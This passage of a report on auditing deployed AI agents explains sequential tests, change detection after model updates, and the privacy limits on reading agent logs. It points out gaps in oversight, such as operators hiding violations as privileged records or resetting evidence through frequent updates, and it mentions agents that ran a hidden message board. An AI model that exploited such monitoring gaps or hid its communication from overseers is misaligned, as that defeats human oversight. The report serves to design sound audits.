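Two auditors who draw their samples independently may multiply their e-values. If they average the e-values instead, they have to fix the weights before seeing the data, whether or not the samples are independent. Using only the larger e-value would raise the risk of a false alarm to as much as 2%.

### Election audits

Election officials already use tests of this type to decide when to stop an audit. In a risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark introduced in 2008, officials draw random paper ballots and compare them with the reported result until there is strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that an audit will confirm a wrong result.

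The simplest version uses Wald's ratio. Suppose the reported winner of a two-candidate race got 55% of the votes. The audit tries to reject the hypothesis that this candidate actually got 50% or less. Each sampled ballot for the reported winner multiplies the evidence by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. With a risk limit of 5%, officials stop when the evidence reaches 20. If the reported result is accurate, this takes about 600 ballots on average, even in an election with millions of voters.

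Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2017 and still uses the method. Its counties compare each sampled paper ballot with the voting machine's record of that ballot, which requires checking far fewer ballots than looking at the paper alone. Officials start by assuming that the result may be wrong and have to find evidence that it is right. An agent's auditor does the same when she tests the hypothesis that the rate is intolerable before renewing a certificate. Unlike election officials, though, she can't fall back on a full count, because the agent takes 2,000,000 actions a month.

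In 2021, Ian Waudby-Smith, Stark and Aaditya Ramdas published betting versions of these audits that use confidence sequences and adapt the bets to the ballots seen so far. These versions are designed for sampling without replacement from a finite list, and an auditor can sample from a closed list of an agent's actions in the same way.

Drawing without replacement helps most when the list is short. Suppose a small agent performs 1,000 actions a month, four of which would be unlawful at the intolerable rate. If the auditor has reviewed 500 actions and all were lawful, the four would have to be among the remaining 500, and the next draw would have a 1 in 125 chance of finding one instead of 1 in 250. Each clean review therefore counts for more than the one before. If the auditor waits until the month's list is closed, she can rule out four violations after 527 clean reviews instead of 748. For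 the agent in the running example, the reduction is negligible.

### Anytime-valid tests of AI systems

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) applies e-processes to audits in which the auditor searches for weak spots and chooses each test case based on the previous results. The audit tests two hypotheses at once. The first is that the model performs acceptably on every group of inputs above a minimum size, and the model fails the audit if this hypothesis is rejected. The second is that the auditor's search will find a group on which the model doesn't perform acceptably, and the model passes if this hypothesis is rejected.

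Each test stops when its e-process reaches 20. Zhou and colleagues prove that the auditor doesn't have to split her 5% error allowance between the two tests, because at most one of the two hypotheses can be true. The same reasoning lets the certificate's auditor use the full 1% for suspension and the full 5% for renewal, because a rate can't be both tolerable and intolerable. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no such test can usefully pass a model before the auditor has used a preset number of cases, since she might still find a weak spot.

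Zhou and colleagues simulated an AI system that answers science questions and made it worse at advanced chemistry, with 100 repetitions for each setting. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could reject the model's hypothesis after 15 to 25 cases. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often failed to find the weakness, and their tests then frequently passed the system. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake such a pass for proof that the system is robust.

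Another audit tested a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Humans had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. With a required accuracy of 83%, an auditor that learned from earlier results concentrated on the weak categories. Such an auditor would be a useful addition to a legality audit, because an agent can have a tolerable overall rate of unlawful actions and a high rate on one kind of task. If 5% of its actions are refunds and 1 in 100 refunds is unlawful, the refunds add only 1 in 2,000 to the overall rate. But a search for weak spots can't estimate the overall rate, so a certificate that limits that rate still needs the random sample.

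*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) tests a single agent run in progress. A verifier, usually another language model, scores the run after each step. The method learns how the scores of successful and unsuccessful runs differ, then calculates how many times more likely the scores so far are for an unsuccessful run than for a successful one. It stops the run when this ratio crosses a threshold.

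The exact ratio would be an e-process, but Sadhuka and colleagues have to estimate it from past runs, and the estimate may be wrong. They therefore set the threshold using successful runs from a calibration set instead of relying on Ville's inequality. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%, their method stopped 78% of the unsuccessful runs and 31% of the successful ones on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several pieces of information. Applying the verifier's scores directly stopped 84% of the unsuccessful runs, but also 60% of the successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems, their method kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens, the units of text the model processes.

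A 40% false-alarm rate may be acceptable when a false alarm only means repeating a calculation, but it wouldn't be acceptable for suspending a certificate. By the paper's formula, a 1% limit on false alarms would require at least 765 successful calibration runs before the method could stop any run. The method predicts whether a single run will fail, while the audit has to estimate how often the agent's runs break the law. An operator could use the method to stop bad runs, but an auditor would still have to sample the actions that got through.

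*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) comes closest to a certificate. Its example is a hospital that keeps updating its own medical chatbot. Under a contract, at most 5% of the answers the hospital releases may fail an automatic check. This limit applies at every moment to the hospital's own stream of answers, not to an average over many hospitals.

The chatbot has a confidence score for each answer. For each of 15 possible cut-offs, the method runs a separate e-process against the hypothesis that releasing answers at that cut-off would break the limit. It then uses the most permissive cut-off whose e-process has rejected this hypothesis, and releases nothing if there is none. In 480 simulated streams across eight sets of questions, the share of failed answers never exceeded the limit. A competing method designed for changing data exceeded it in 142 of them.

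Khosravi and Huo also arranged the questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders, and the limit held in all 160 streams. But in nine of the 16 cases, their method released no answers. Their summary says the method avoids such refusals in every case, which is true of the main experiments but not of these.

The automatic check in their experiments is always correct and covers every answer, while the legality audit relies on fallible lawyers who read 0.09% of the actions. Their error limits are 5% or higher. Their bet-size formula works poorly for rare violations. In the running example, it would stake only about 0.3% of the money on each review, so an agent that violates the law in 1 of 1,000 actions would need about 330,000 reviews, or 15 years at 60 a day, to reach an e-value of 20 against the hypothesis of 1 in 250. The bet based on Wald's ratio takes about a month. An authority that adopts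 an anytime-valid method should therefore check how fast the evidence grows at its own rates, because a valid test can still be too slow to be useful.

### The cost in power

Ramdas and colleagues acknowledge that being able to look at any time may reduce power, the chance of catching a bad agent. The table compares an e-process that bets on 1 in 250 with a test run once, on the day in question. Both limit false alarms to 1%, and the agent is at the intolerable rate.

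| Day | Reviews | Chance of suspension, single look on that day | Chance of suspension by that day, e-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,800 | 58% | 56% |
| 66 | 3,960 | 95% | 90% |

An auditor who knew she would look only once, on day 66, would do better with the fixed test. But she could not suspend any bad agent before then, whereas the e-process suspends more than half of them in the first month. For renewal, the e-process requires 249 extra clean reviews if the auditor bets on the tolerable rate.

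Some of the loss comes from overshoot, which, as in Wald's test, keeps the actual risk of a false alarm below the permitted 1%. Some comes from guarding against later checks of the data that the auditor may never make.

*Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) shows how to recover some of the lost power when the audit ends. At the last look, the auditor multiplies the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1. If the evidence against a tolerable rate has stopped at 30, she would have a 30% chance of suspending the certificate, and the total risk of a false alarm would still be at most 1%. But an operator who lost a certificate this way could reasonably complain that another operator with an identical record might have kept its own. An authority would probably do better to accept the lower power or pay for more reviews.

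## Detecting a rise in violations after an update or a change in use

The longer an e-process runs on a lawful agent, the longer it takes to detect a later rise in violations. Suppose the agent in the example stays at the tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000 for 20,000 reviews, or about eleven months. Each review lowers the log ratio by 0.0016 on average, so the ratio ends up near −32. An update then raises the violation rate to 1 in 250. Each review after that adds 0.00255 on average, and the log ratio must rise from −32 to 4.6 for the e-process to reach 100 and the auditor to suspend the agent. That takes about 14,500 more reviews, or eight months, in which the agent commits some 64,000 unlawful actions. If the violation rate had been 1 in 250 from the first day, the auditor would have suspended the agent after about 2,000 reviews.

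### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a remedy called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The auditor adds 1.386 for each violation and subtracts 0.0030 for each lawful action, as in Wald's test, but resets the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero. After eleven lawful months, the sum is therefore near zero instead of at −32.

The first violation after a clean stretch raises the sum to 1.39, and lawful actions then lower it. If violations continue at one every 250 reviews, each adds 1.39 and the lawful actions in between subtract only 0.75, so the sum climbs by an average of about 0.00255 per review. With an alarm threshold of 13.8, the natural logarithm of one million, a rise in the violation rate to 1 in 250 sets off the alarm after about 13.8 / 0.00255 = 5,400 reviews, or 90 days. This estimate is about 200 reviews too high because it ignores overshoot and the resets.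 A rise to 1 in 50 sets off the alarm after only about 560 reviews.

The test is slow to detect smaller rises. If the violation rate rises only to 1 in 500, the sum still tends to drift downward, because the bet is on a rate of 1 in 250, and the alarm takes more than four years on average.

### The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic

A variation on the betting game explains both CUSUM and its main rival, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. Before every review, a new sceptic arrives with $1 and stakes it on the same ticket as before, which pays $4 or $0.997. She then stakes everything she has at every later review. CUSUM tracks the money of the currently richest sceptic, while the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the total held by all of them.

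After each sampled action, the auditor adds 1 to the statistic for the new bettor's dollar, then multiplies the sum by 4 if the action was a violation or by 0.997 if it was lawful. If the first action is a violation and the second is lawful, the statistic goes from 0 to 4 and then to (4 + 1) × 0.997, or about 4.99. During a long lawful stretch it settles at about 332, where the 1 added at each action offsets the 0.3% reduction.

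While the violation rate is tolerable, no ticket returns more than its price on average. One sceptic arrives with $1 at each review, so after n reviews the sceptics together have at most n dollars on average. If the auditor raises the alarm when their total reaches $1,000,000, false alarms are at least a million reviews apart on average, or about 46 years at 60 reviews a day. CUSUM has the same guarantee at the same threshold, because it tracks only the richest sceptic, who never has more than all of them together.

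The guarantee is close to the actual value for Shiryaev–Roberts and very far from it for CUSUM. The table gives approximate averages for an agent whose violation rate stays exactly at the tolerable rate and then rises to 1 in 250.

| Monitor | Threshold | Reviews between false alarms | Reviews to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One e-process since the start, after 20,000 reviews | 100 | 1% total risk | 14,500 |
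| CUSUM | 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 5,400 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 1,000,000 | 1.6 million | 3,000 |
| CUSUM, lower threshold | 1,030 | 1 million | 2,700 |

CUSUM with a log-scale threshold of 13.8 is therefore far more cautious than necessary for an auditor who wants a million reviews between false alarms. She can lower the threshold to 6.9, which is 1,030 on the original scale, and halve the detection delay. When she knows the violation rates before and after the change, CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any method with the same time between false alarms.

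### Why a permanent monitor needs a different error limit

A single Wald test keeps the total chance of a false alarm within 1%, but a monitor that keeps restarting can't, because if it runs forever, a chance cluster of violations will eventually reach the threshold. Statisticians therefore judge such a monitor by its average run length, the average number of observations before a false alarm.

An auditor who limits the total risk of ever wrongly suspending the certificate will detect rises more slowly. She could start a new e-process each month, give the k-th one a starting stake of 1/(k(k + 1)) dollars, and suspend when their total reaches $100. The stakes add up to at most $1, so the total risk never exceeds 1%. But later tests start with less money, so they take longer to detect a rise. Detecting a rise at the start of the first month takes about 2,100 reviews, compared with 3,800 for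 one in the twelfth month and 5,600 for one after ten years. Because the delay grows slowly, it may be acceptable to an authority that can't tolerate wrongful suspensions continuing at a steady rate.

A rule with a long average run length can also raise most of its alarms early. Cao (2026) constructs such a rule in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*. In a version with round numbers, the rule raises the alarm at the first review with 99% probability, so almost every agent loses its certificate immediately. Otherwise it waits 100 million reviews on average, which brings its average run length to about a million reviews.

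Cao proves that with CUSUM or Shiryaev–Roberts, the chance of a false alarm within m observations is at most m divided by the threshold. With a threshold of one million, that is at most 2.2% over a year of 21,900 reviews. Raising the Shiryaev–Roberts threshold to 2.2 million would bring the yearly risk within 1%, but detection would take about 300 more reviews. An authority that monitors many agents should still expect false alarms. If each of 1,000 certificates has a false alarm about once per million reviews, the authority would see one about every 17 days.

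### E-detectors

The classical versions of these methods work only if the auditor knows the distribution of the data before the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) removes this requirement. An e-detector is a non-negative statistic that meets one condition: if no change occurs, its expected value when the auditor stops is at most the expected number of observations, whatever stopping rule the auditor uses. The sceptics' combined money meets this definition whether or not the observations are independent. The violation rate may vary below the limit, and the timing and nature of the change may depend on what happened earlier. If the auditor raises the alarm when an e-detector reaches 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α.

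Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the points by which the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, won or lost each game from 2010 to 2018. These margins do not fit a convenient distribution. The researchers assumed only that no margin exceeds 80 points, and looked for a change from an average of −1 or worse to one above +1. With a threshold of 1,000 games, the e-detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

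They recommend Shiryaev–Roberts over CUSUM when the threshold has to be 1/α, because it always raises the alarm at least as early. Audits with yes-or-no verdicts are an exception, because the lower CUSUM threshold of 1,030 stays valid there without a fixed model. A lower chance of violation at any review can only delay a CUSUM alarm, so an agent whose chance never exceeds 1 in 1,000 runs at least as long before a false alarm as one whose chance is always exactly 1 in 1,000. This argument doesn't hold for weighted samples or partial scores, so the auditor needs the general threshold of 1/α for those.

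An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the auditor can split the stake between bets on violation rates of 1 in 250 and 1 in 500. This lets her detect smaller rises, much as she would hedge in a single test.

### A new version, a new mix of tasks, or a new law

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in prompts and user populations, model updates, and adversarial use among the reasons to monitor a model after release. How an auditor should treat old evidence depends on which of these has happened and on whether the auditor wants to suspend or renew the certificate.

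The evidence for suspension can keep accumulating across updates, changes in use and changes in the law, because the e-detector tests only whether the agent's violation rate has stayed tolerable. If it restarted at every update, an operator who shipped a minor update every two weeks would almost never face an alarm, even if its agent's violation rate was intolerable. In two weeks the auditor reviews 840 actions, which contain 3.4 violations on average at the intolerable rate, and CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8 can't raise an alarm on fewer than ten.

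Carrying violations over can unfairly penalize a version in which the problem is fixed, since it may start with a sum close to the threshold. The auditor can also keep a second statistic that restarts at each version. If only the statistic that carries over has crossed the threshold, a version that no longer runs may be at fault, which matters in deciding how long a suspension should last.

The evidence for renewal is different because it has to describe the agent as it will act next.

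After an update to a new model version, the auditor should discard the evidence from the old one. Carrying over a discounted share of that evidence, as in Bhardwaj's warm start, raises the risk of wrongly renewing an intolerable version. Raising the renewal threshold enough to restore the 5% limit would exactly cancel the head start. The discount saves reviews only if the auditor assumes that the versions behave alike.

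She could test the assumption. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, consider a regulator who has certified a model and can reach the deployed version only through its public interface. The regulator sends each prompt to both versions, scores the answers for some behaviour, and bets on a difference between the scores. A small neural network trained on earlier prompts sets the bets. The regulator can choose a tolerance so that small differences don't count.

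Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models step by step and measured how toxic their answers became. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the altered versions closest to the original. It raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of comparisons between a model and itself. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that two versions are the same. In 2,000 actions, an agent commits on average two violations at the tolerable rate and eight at the intolerable one, a difference much harder to detect than a general change in tone. Replaying real payments and messages would also require a simulated environment.

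When the mix of users or tasks changes, the auditor can keep the old evidence by reweighting it. In the earlier example, refunds make up 5% of the actions and are unlawful 1 time in 100, and the overall rate is 1 in 1,000. If refunds grow to 40% of the work, the overall rate rises to about 1 in 230, even though the agent handles each type of task as before. Each old verdict on a refund should then count eight times as much, and every other verdict about 0.63 times as much. But a month's 1,800 old reviews include only about 90 refunds, so there is little evidence about what is now 40% of the work. A type of task that the agent has never done before has no old evidence to reweight. The method also assumes that the violation rate within each type has stayed the same, which may be false if new users give different instructions.

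When the law changes, the agent's records stay accurate but some verdicts become obsolete. If the new law concerns marketing messages, and these make up 10% of a month's sample, a lawyer can judge those 180 actions again in three days of review and keep the other verdicts. This shows whether the agent's past actions would be lawful under the new rule, which is most useful as a warning before the law takes effect. Once the operator has changed the agent's instructions to comply, the agent is a new version and the auditor needs new evidence.

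Monitoring the agent's inputs won't reveal a change of this kind because the inputs look the same before and after it. In Solozobov's card-fraud simulation, signals that didn't use true labels failed for the same reason.

### Experiments with deployed models

Most experiments concern classifiers and question-answering systems with error rates far above 1 in 1,000. They are therefore better evidence of which designs work than of how quickly an audit of lawfulness would detect a rise in violations.

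Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore harmless changes in the data. Their test raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the model's current error rate exceeds an upper confidence limit on its error rate before release plus a tolerance. They corrupted images of handwritten digits in several ways and fed them, in batches of 50, to a network trained on clean images. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently raised the error rate by more than the allowed 10 percentage points, although to a person this is arguably the mildest corruption. When they added three levels of artificial fog to photographs, only the thickest was consistently harmful.

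The test needs true labels, as the audit does. For drifting data it tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long good record can again hide a recent rise. After 20,000 reviews at 1 violation in 1,000, an agent that moves to 1 in 250 needs another 10,000 reviews before its average passes 1 in 500. For sudden changes, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation, which is the idea behind CUSUM. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies another change detector to the same problem and finds that the expected delay shrinks as the change becomes more harmful.

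*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the risk at any moment, rather than the average risk, exceeds a fixed limit, and its betting method has a guaranteed false-alarm rate. This suits a certificate with a daily limit better. But the method multiplies its evidence into a single running product, which a long safe period can still shrink unless the bets stay small.

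Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add machine-made labels to scarce human ones. They monitored a small language model answering exam-style questions, with one human label and 15 machine labels at each step, and made the questions harder from step 200. The average error rate crossed its limit at step 280. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, or about 450 with the strongest labelling model, against 530 with human labels alone. False alarms stayed below the 15% target, but a 1% target would lengthen the delays. The 30-step saving is modest and would probably be smaller for rare violations, where a labelling model's false findings outnumber the real ones.

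Monitoring the inputs takes less work because it needs no labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tracked the scores that four safety filters gave to incoming prompts. Across 800 simulated streams, the monitor detected 86.8% of the changes, after about 40 prompts on average with a window of 100. The changed streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts after a harmless baseline, so the result shows that the monitor detects a change in traffic, but not whether the filters had become less accurate. With the mixed traffic of real use, false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated the monitor. An agent that gains a new group of customers would cause the same problem.

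In Cao's monitor, a change in the inputs only leads to more labeling, and only the labels can raise an alarm. He tested this on US census data with a threshold of one million and a budget for labeling 0.2% to 1% of cases. In one task, he applied a model trained to predict income in California to other places. Its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and fell to 14.9% in Washington, DC, although the inputs had shifted by a similar amount in both places.

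Across two tasks with harmful shifts, the input-triggered monitor needed about 840 to 2,230 cases to detect the change. The best of three methods that used only past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long. When Cao changed the errors but left the inputs alone, the ranking reversed. With a 1% budget on the income task, a label-only monitor needed about 4,900 cases on average, while the input-triggered one missed the change in 153 of 500 runs of 200,000 cases. A hybrid of the two needed about 9,600 cases and missed no changes.

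An auditor could use the hybrid by keeping the 60 random reviews every day and ordering extra ones when the mix of actions changes. She would need to cap the extra reviews, because Cao's monitor triggered requests for more than 99.7% of all labels after the harmless move to Washington. For the example agent, that would mean about 66,000 reviews a day.

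## Privacy limits on reading agent logs

To review an action, the auditor reads the agent's log, which can contain a patient's test results, a draft contract or a quarrel between two employees. The law or a contract may forbid her to read it. Some of the actions she samples will therefore go unreviewed, and she has to decide what to assume about them.

### What keeps the auditor from the records

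In the EU, the main obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An operator that shows logs to an auditor is processing personal data, which Article 6 allows on only six grounds. One is consent, but the user's consent doesn't cover other people in the log, such as those the agent messaged. Another is a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned, though those people can dispute that it does. A legal obligation is a safer ground, so a legislature that wants sampling audits should write the auditor's access into law.

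Article 5 of the GDPR limits personal data to what the purpose requires (data minimisation). This favours a random sample over a full copy, but it also restricts how much of the surrounding task a reviewer may open. Article 9 bans the processing of special categories of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, with listed exceptions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. A pharmacy order may therefore fall under the ban, and the auditor can't know this before opening the record.

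Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. In the United States, a client who lets an outsider read them may lose the protection, so a law firm that uses an agent has good reason to refuse auditors access to its logs. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle because a confidentiality agreement usually protects them. Some business customers' contracts require the provider to delete their data as soon as a task ends, which may leave auditors nothing to read.

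Many users also haven't agreed to outside review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action in which two ChatGPT users allege that OpenAI let third-party companies review millions of conversations without consent. An operator that opened its logs to an auditor without telling its users could face a similar suit.

### The order to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs

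In a New York copyright case, a court weighed users' privacy against the need for a random sample. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) traces the dispute over the ChatGPT logs. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of them, and in July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million. They accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works, but on 7 November Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample.

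The random sample covers December 2022 to November 2024. It leaves out business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Only the publishers' lawyers and expert analysts may see it, under a protective order that restricts its use.

OpenAI told the court that it knew of no earlier order to produce personal information on this scale (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) quotes the letter). OpenAI's public statement, *Fighting NYT user privacy invasion*, stressed that the conversations were highly personal and that the people in them had nothing to do with the lawsuit. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, an opinion piece, attacked the safeguards and argued that researchers can trace much supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. Lawyers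 quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* thought this was very unlikely here because the lawyers receiving the logs have no reason to try. Both points can be true, since removing names protects people much better when few others see the text.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order together gave enough protection, and that Wang had no duty to choose the least burdensome method. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. But he was reviewing Wang's decision, and ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as concluding only that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", not that she had struck the best balance.

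The parties then disputed the quality of the sample. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* that on 15 January Wang called OpenAI's redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them, removing less text. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

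In July the publishers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and redacted the rest until they were unusable (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted by Crane-Newman in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*, published by the New York Daily News, itself a plaintiff. On 14 August OpenAI asked the judge to reject the sanctions, arguing that it had neither violated a preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York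 Times*).

An auditor of agents couldn't rely on this order, because it concerns evidence in a US lawsuit. Under the GDPR, users' voluntary sharing of their data wouldn't by itself justify a new use. But an audit law has to make the same kind of choice the court faced. OpenAI's proposed search would have exposed fewer people but let OpenAI control what the publishers could see. Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that the publishers could then have argued that they had no way to check whether the results were complete. The allegations about deleted and replaced logs, if true, also show why an auditor needs a sealed list of actions before the draw.

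### How much 2% of unread actions can hide

Suppose that privilege, privacy law and contracts put 2% of the example agent's actions out of reach. This is the unreviewable share, and it amounts to 40,000 of the 2,000,000 actions a month. The auditor finds that the other 98% violate the law at the tolerable rate of 1 in 1,000. If every unread action were unlawful, the overall rate would be

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%

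This is 21 times the tolerable rate and more than five times the intolerable one. If every unread action were lawful, the overall rate would be 0.098%. Reading more of the 98% would not narrow this range, because its width comes entirely from the actions that nobody reads. The economist Charles Manski made such worst-case bounds a standard tool for missing data.

The table shows the overall rate for different shares of unreviewable actions, with the rate among actions the auditor can read fixed at 1 in 1,000.

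| Unreviewable share | If unread actions are ten times as often unlawful | If all unread actions are unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 990 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.3% | 1 in 970 | 1 in 250 |
| 2% | 1 in 850 | 1 in 48 |
| 10% | 1 in 530 | 1 in 10 |

Without any assumption about the unread actions, the auditor can exclude the intolerable rate only if the unreviewable share is below 0.3%.

The sequential tests have the same problem. About 36 of the month's 1,800 draws will fall on actions that the auditor can't read. If she treats them like pending cases, which count as lawful for suspension and as violations for renewal, she will never renew the certificate. An unreadable action turns up about once every 50 reviews, and each one offsets the evidence from about 461 lawful actions. If she skips them and draws replacements, the test works normally, but the certificate covers only the actions she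 can read, and its text must include that limit.

### Assumptions and substitute checks

The worst case is extreme. With 2% unread, the overall rate becomes intolerable only if about 15% of the unread actions are unlawful, which is 150 times the rate among the actions that were read. An authority might reasonably assume that this doesn't happen in a hospital's appointment system. It should be more careful when the operator decides which actions count as privileged, because the operator could hide unlawful actions by classifying them that way. The criteria should therefore be fixed before the sample is drawn, and the authority should ask why if the unreviewable share rises.

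Records about an action can reduce the uncertainty even when its content is unread. For example, the gateway's log may show that 25,000 of the 40,000 unread actions were edits to the user's own calendar. If the authority accepts these as lawful, the worst case falls from 2.1% to about 0.85%. Bank statements can similarly confirm the amount and recipient of a payment, but not the reason for it.

A more effective check is to let someone other than the auditor read a few of the unread actions. US courts sometimes appoint a special master, an independent lawyer who sorts seized files and keeps privileged ones from the prosecutors. A similar lawyer could read a random sample of the 40,000 unread actions and tell the auditor only whether each was lawful. If 15% of the 40,000 were unlawful, 19 random reviews would all be clean less than 5% of the time. So 19 clean reviews exclude an intolerable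 overall rate with 95% confidence, as long as the rate among the other actions is 1 in 1,000. With 299 clean reviews, which take five days, the upper limit on the unlawful rate falls to 1% for the unread actions and 1 in 850 overall. This doesn't work for data the provider has already deleted.

An operator might instead offer a panel of users who consent to having their logs reviewed. Suppose the panel accounts for 10% of the actions and its violation rate is 1 in 2,000, while everyone else's is 1 in 200. The overall rate is about 1 in 220, which is intolerable. But 1,800 reviews of the panel's actions would contain at most two violations 94% of the time, in which case the auditor would renew the certificate.

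Such a gap is plausible because people who use an agent for fraud have a strong reason to refuse. Weighting the panel to match all users by age or industry wouldn't correct this, since honest and dishonest users can have the same age and industry. The operator could also run a more careful version of the agent for panel members. Drawing the action first and then asking the user for consent is better, because the auditor can count the refusals and add them to the unreviewable share.

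### Review on the operator's premises

An auditor can read the records inside the company and leave without copies. This keeps the logs from other outsiders, but she still sees them, so she would need to be under a legal duty of secrecy, as tax inspectors are. This doesn't weaken the test, because she can judge every action in full.

Outside researchers have already worked this way. According to MINT Research, three reviewers whose report METR published spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. A company that controls the building can also slow the work. In the copyright case, the publishers had to inspect OpenAI's training data in a single room in San Francisco, and they complain of numerous cross-country trips. An auditor who comes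 every day for 60 reviews needs a permanent desk or a secure remote connection, and independence from the company that hosts her.

### Redaction

Redaction hides names, addresses and other details even from the reviewer. The publishers claim that OpenAI's software made about 19 billion automatic redactions in the 20 million conversations, according to *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site. That would average 950 per conversation.

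Heavy redaction causes reviewers to make mistakes and also increases the unreviewable share. If it leaves a reviewer unable to judge three of a day's 60 actions, both the unreviewable share and the worst case rise by five percentage points. Stable pseudonyms do less damage. If the software replaces each person's name and address with the same code throughout a task, the reviewer can still see that a message meant for person A went to person B. But she can't see whether B was a doctor or a journalist, which may determine whether sending it was lawful.

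### Secure computing environments

With a secure enclave, nobody has to read the logs. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. MINT Research describes a test that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran in such an enclave at Google in the summer of 2026. AVERI wanted to test Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google the questions, and Google didn't want to hand over the model. The enclave ran the code only after both sides had approved it. AVERI then graded the answers itself.

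The enclave slowed the computation by less than 5%, according to the chip maker's measurements, and most of the burden came from legal agreements and code review. The test also did not fully meet its design. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that AVERI could inspect, and Google's own services signed the proof of what the enclave was running. AVERI accepted both limitations, but an auditor who distrusts the operator might not.

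An audit could use an enclave to run an agreed program on the 40,000 unread actions and release only the number it flags. Suppose the program, like the imperfect reviewer in the earlier example, recognises 80% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of lawful actions. If the unread actions violate the law at the tolerable rate, it will flag about 232. The auditor can't look at them, so she may want to assume, pessimistically, that every flag is correct and that the program found only a fifth of the violations. That would mean about 1,160 violations among the unread actions and an overall rate of about 1 in 640, compared with 1 in 48 when she knew nothing about the unread actions. This estimate still depends on the program finding at least a fifth of the violations, which nobody can check without reading some of the records.

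### Automated summaries: Clio and Urania

AI companies already study private conversations through automated summaries. In Anthropic's Clio, published in 2024, a language model describes each conversation and a program groups similar descriptions. The model then summarizes each group without private details, and the system drops groups that are too small. Analysts see only the summaries, so privacy depends largely on how well the model leaves out those details.

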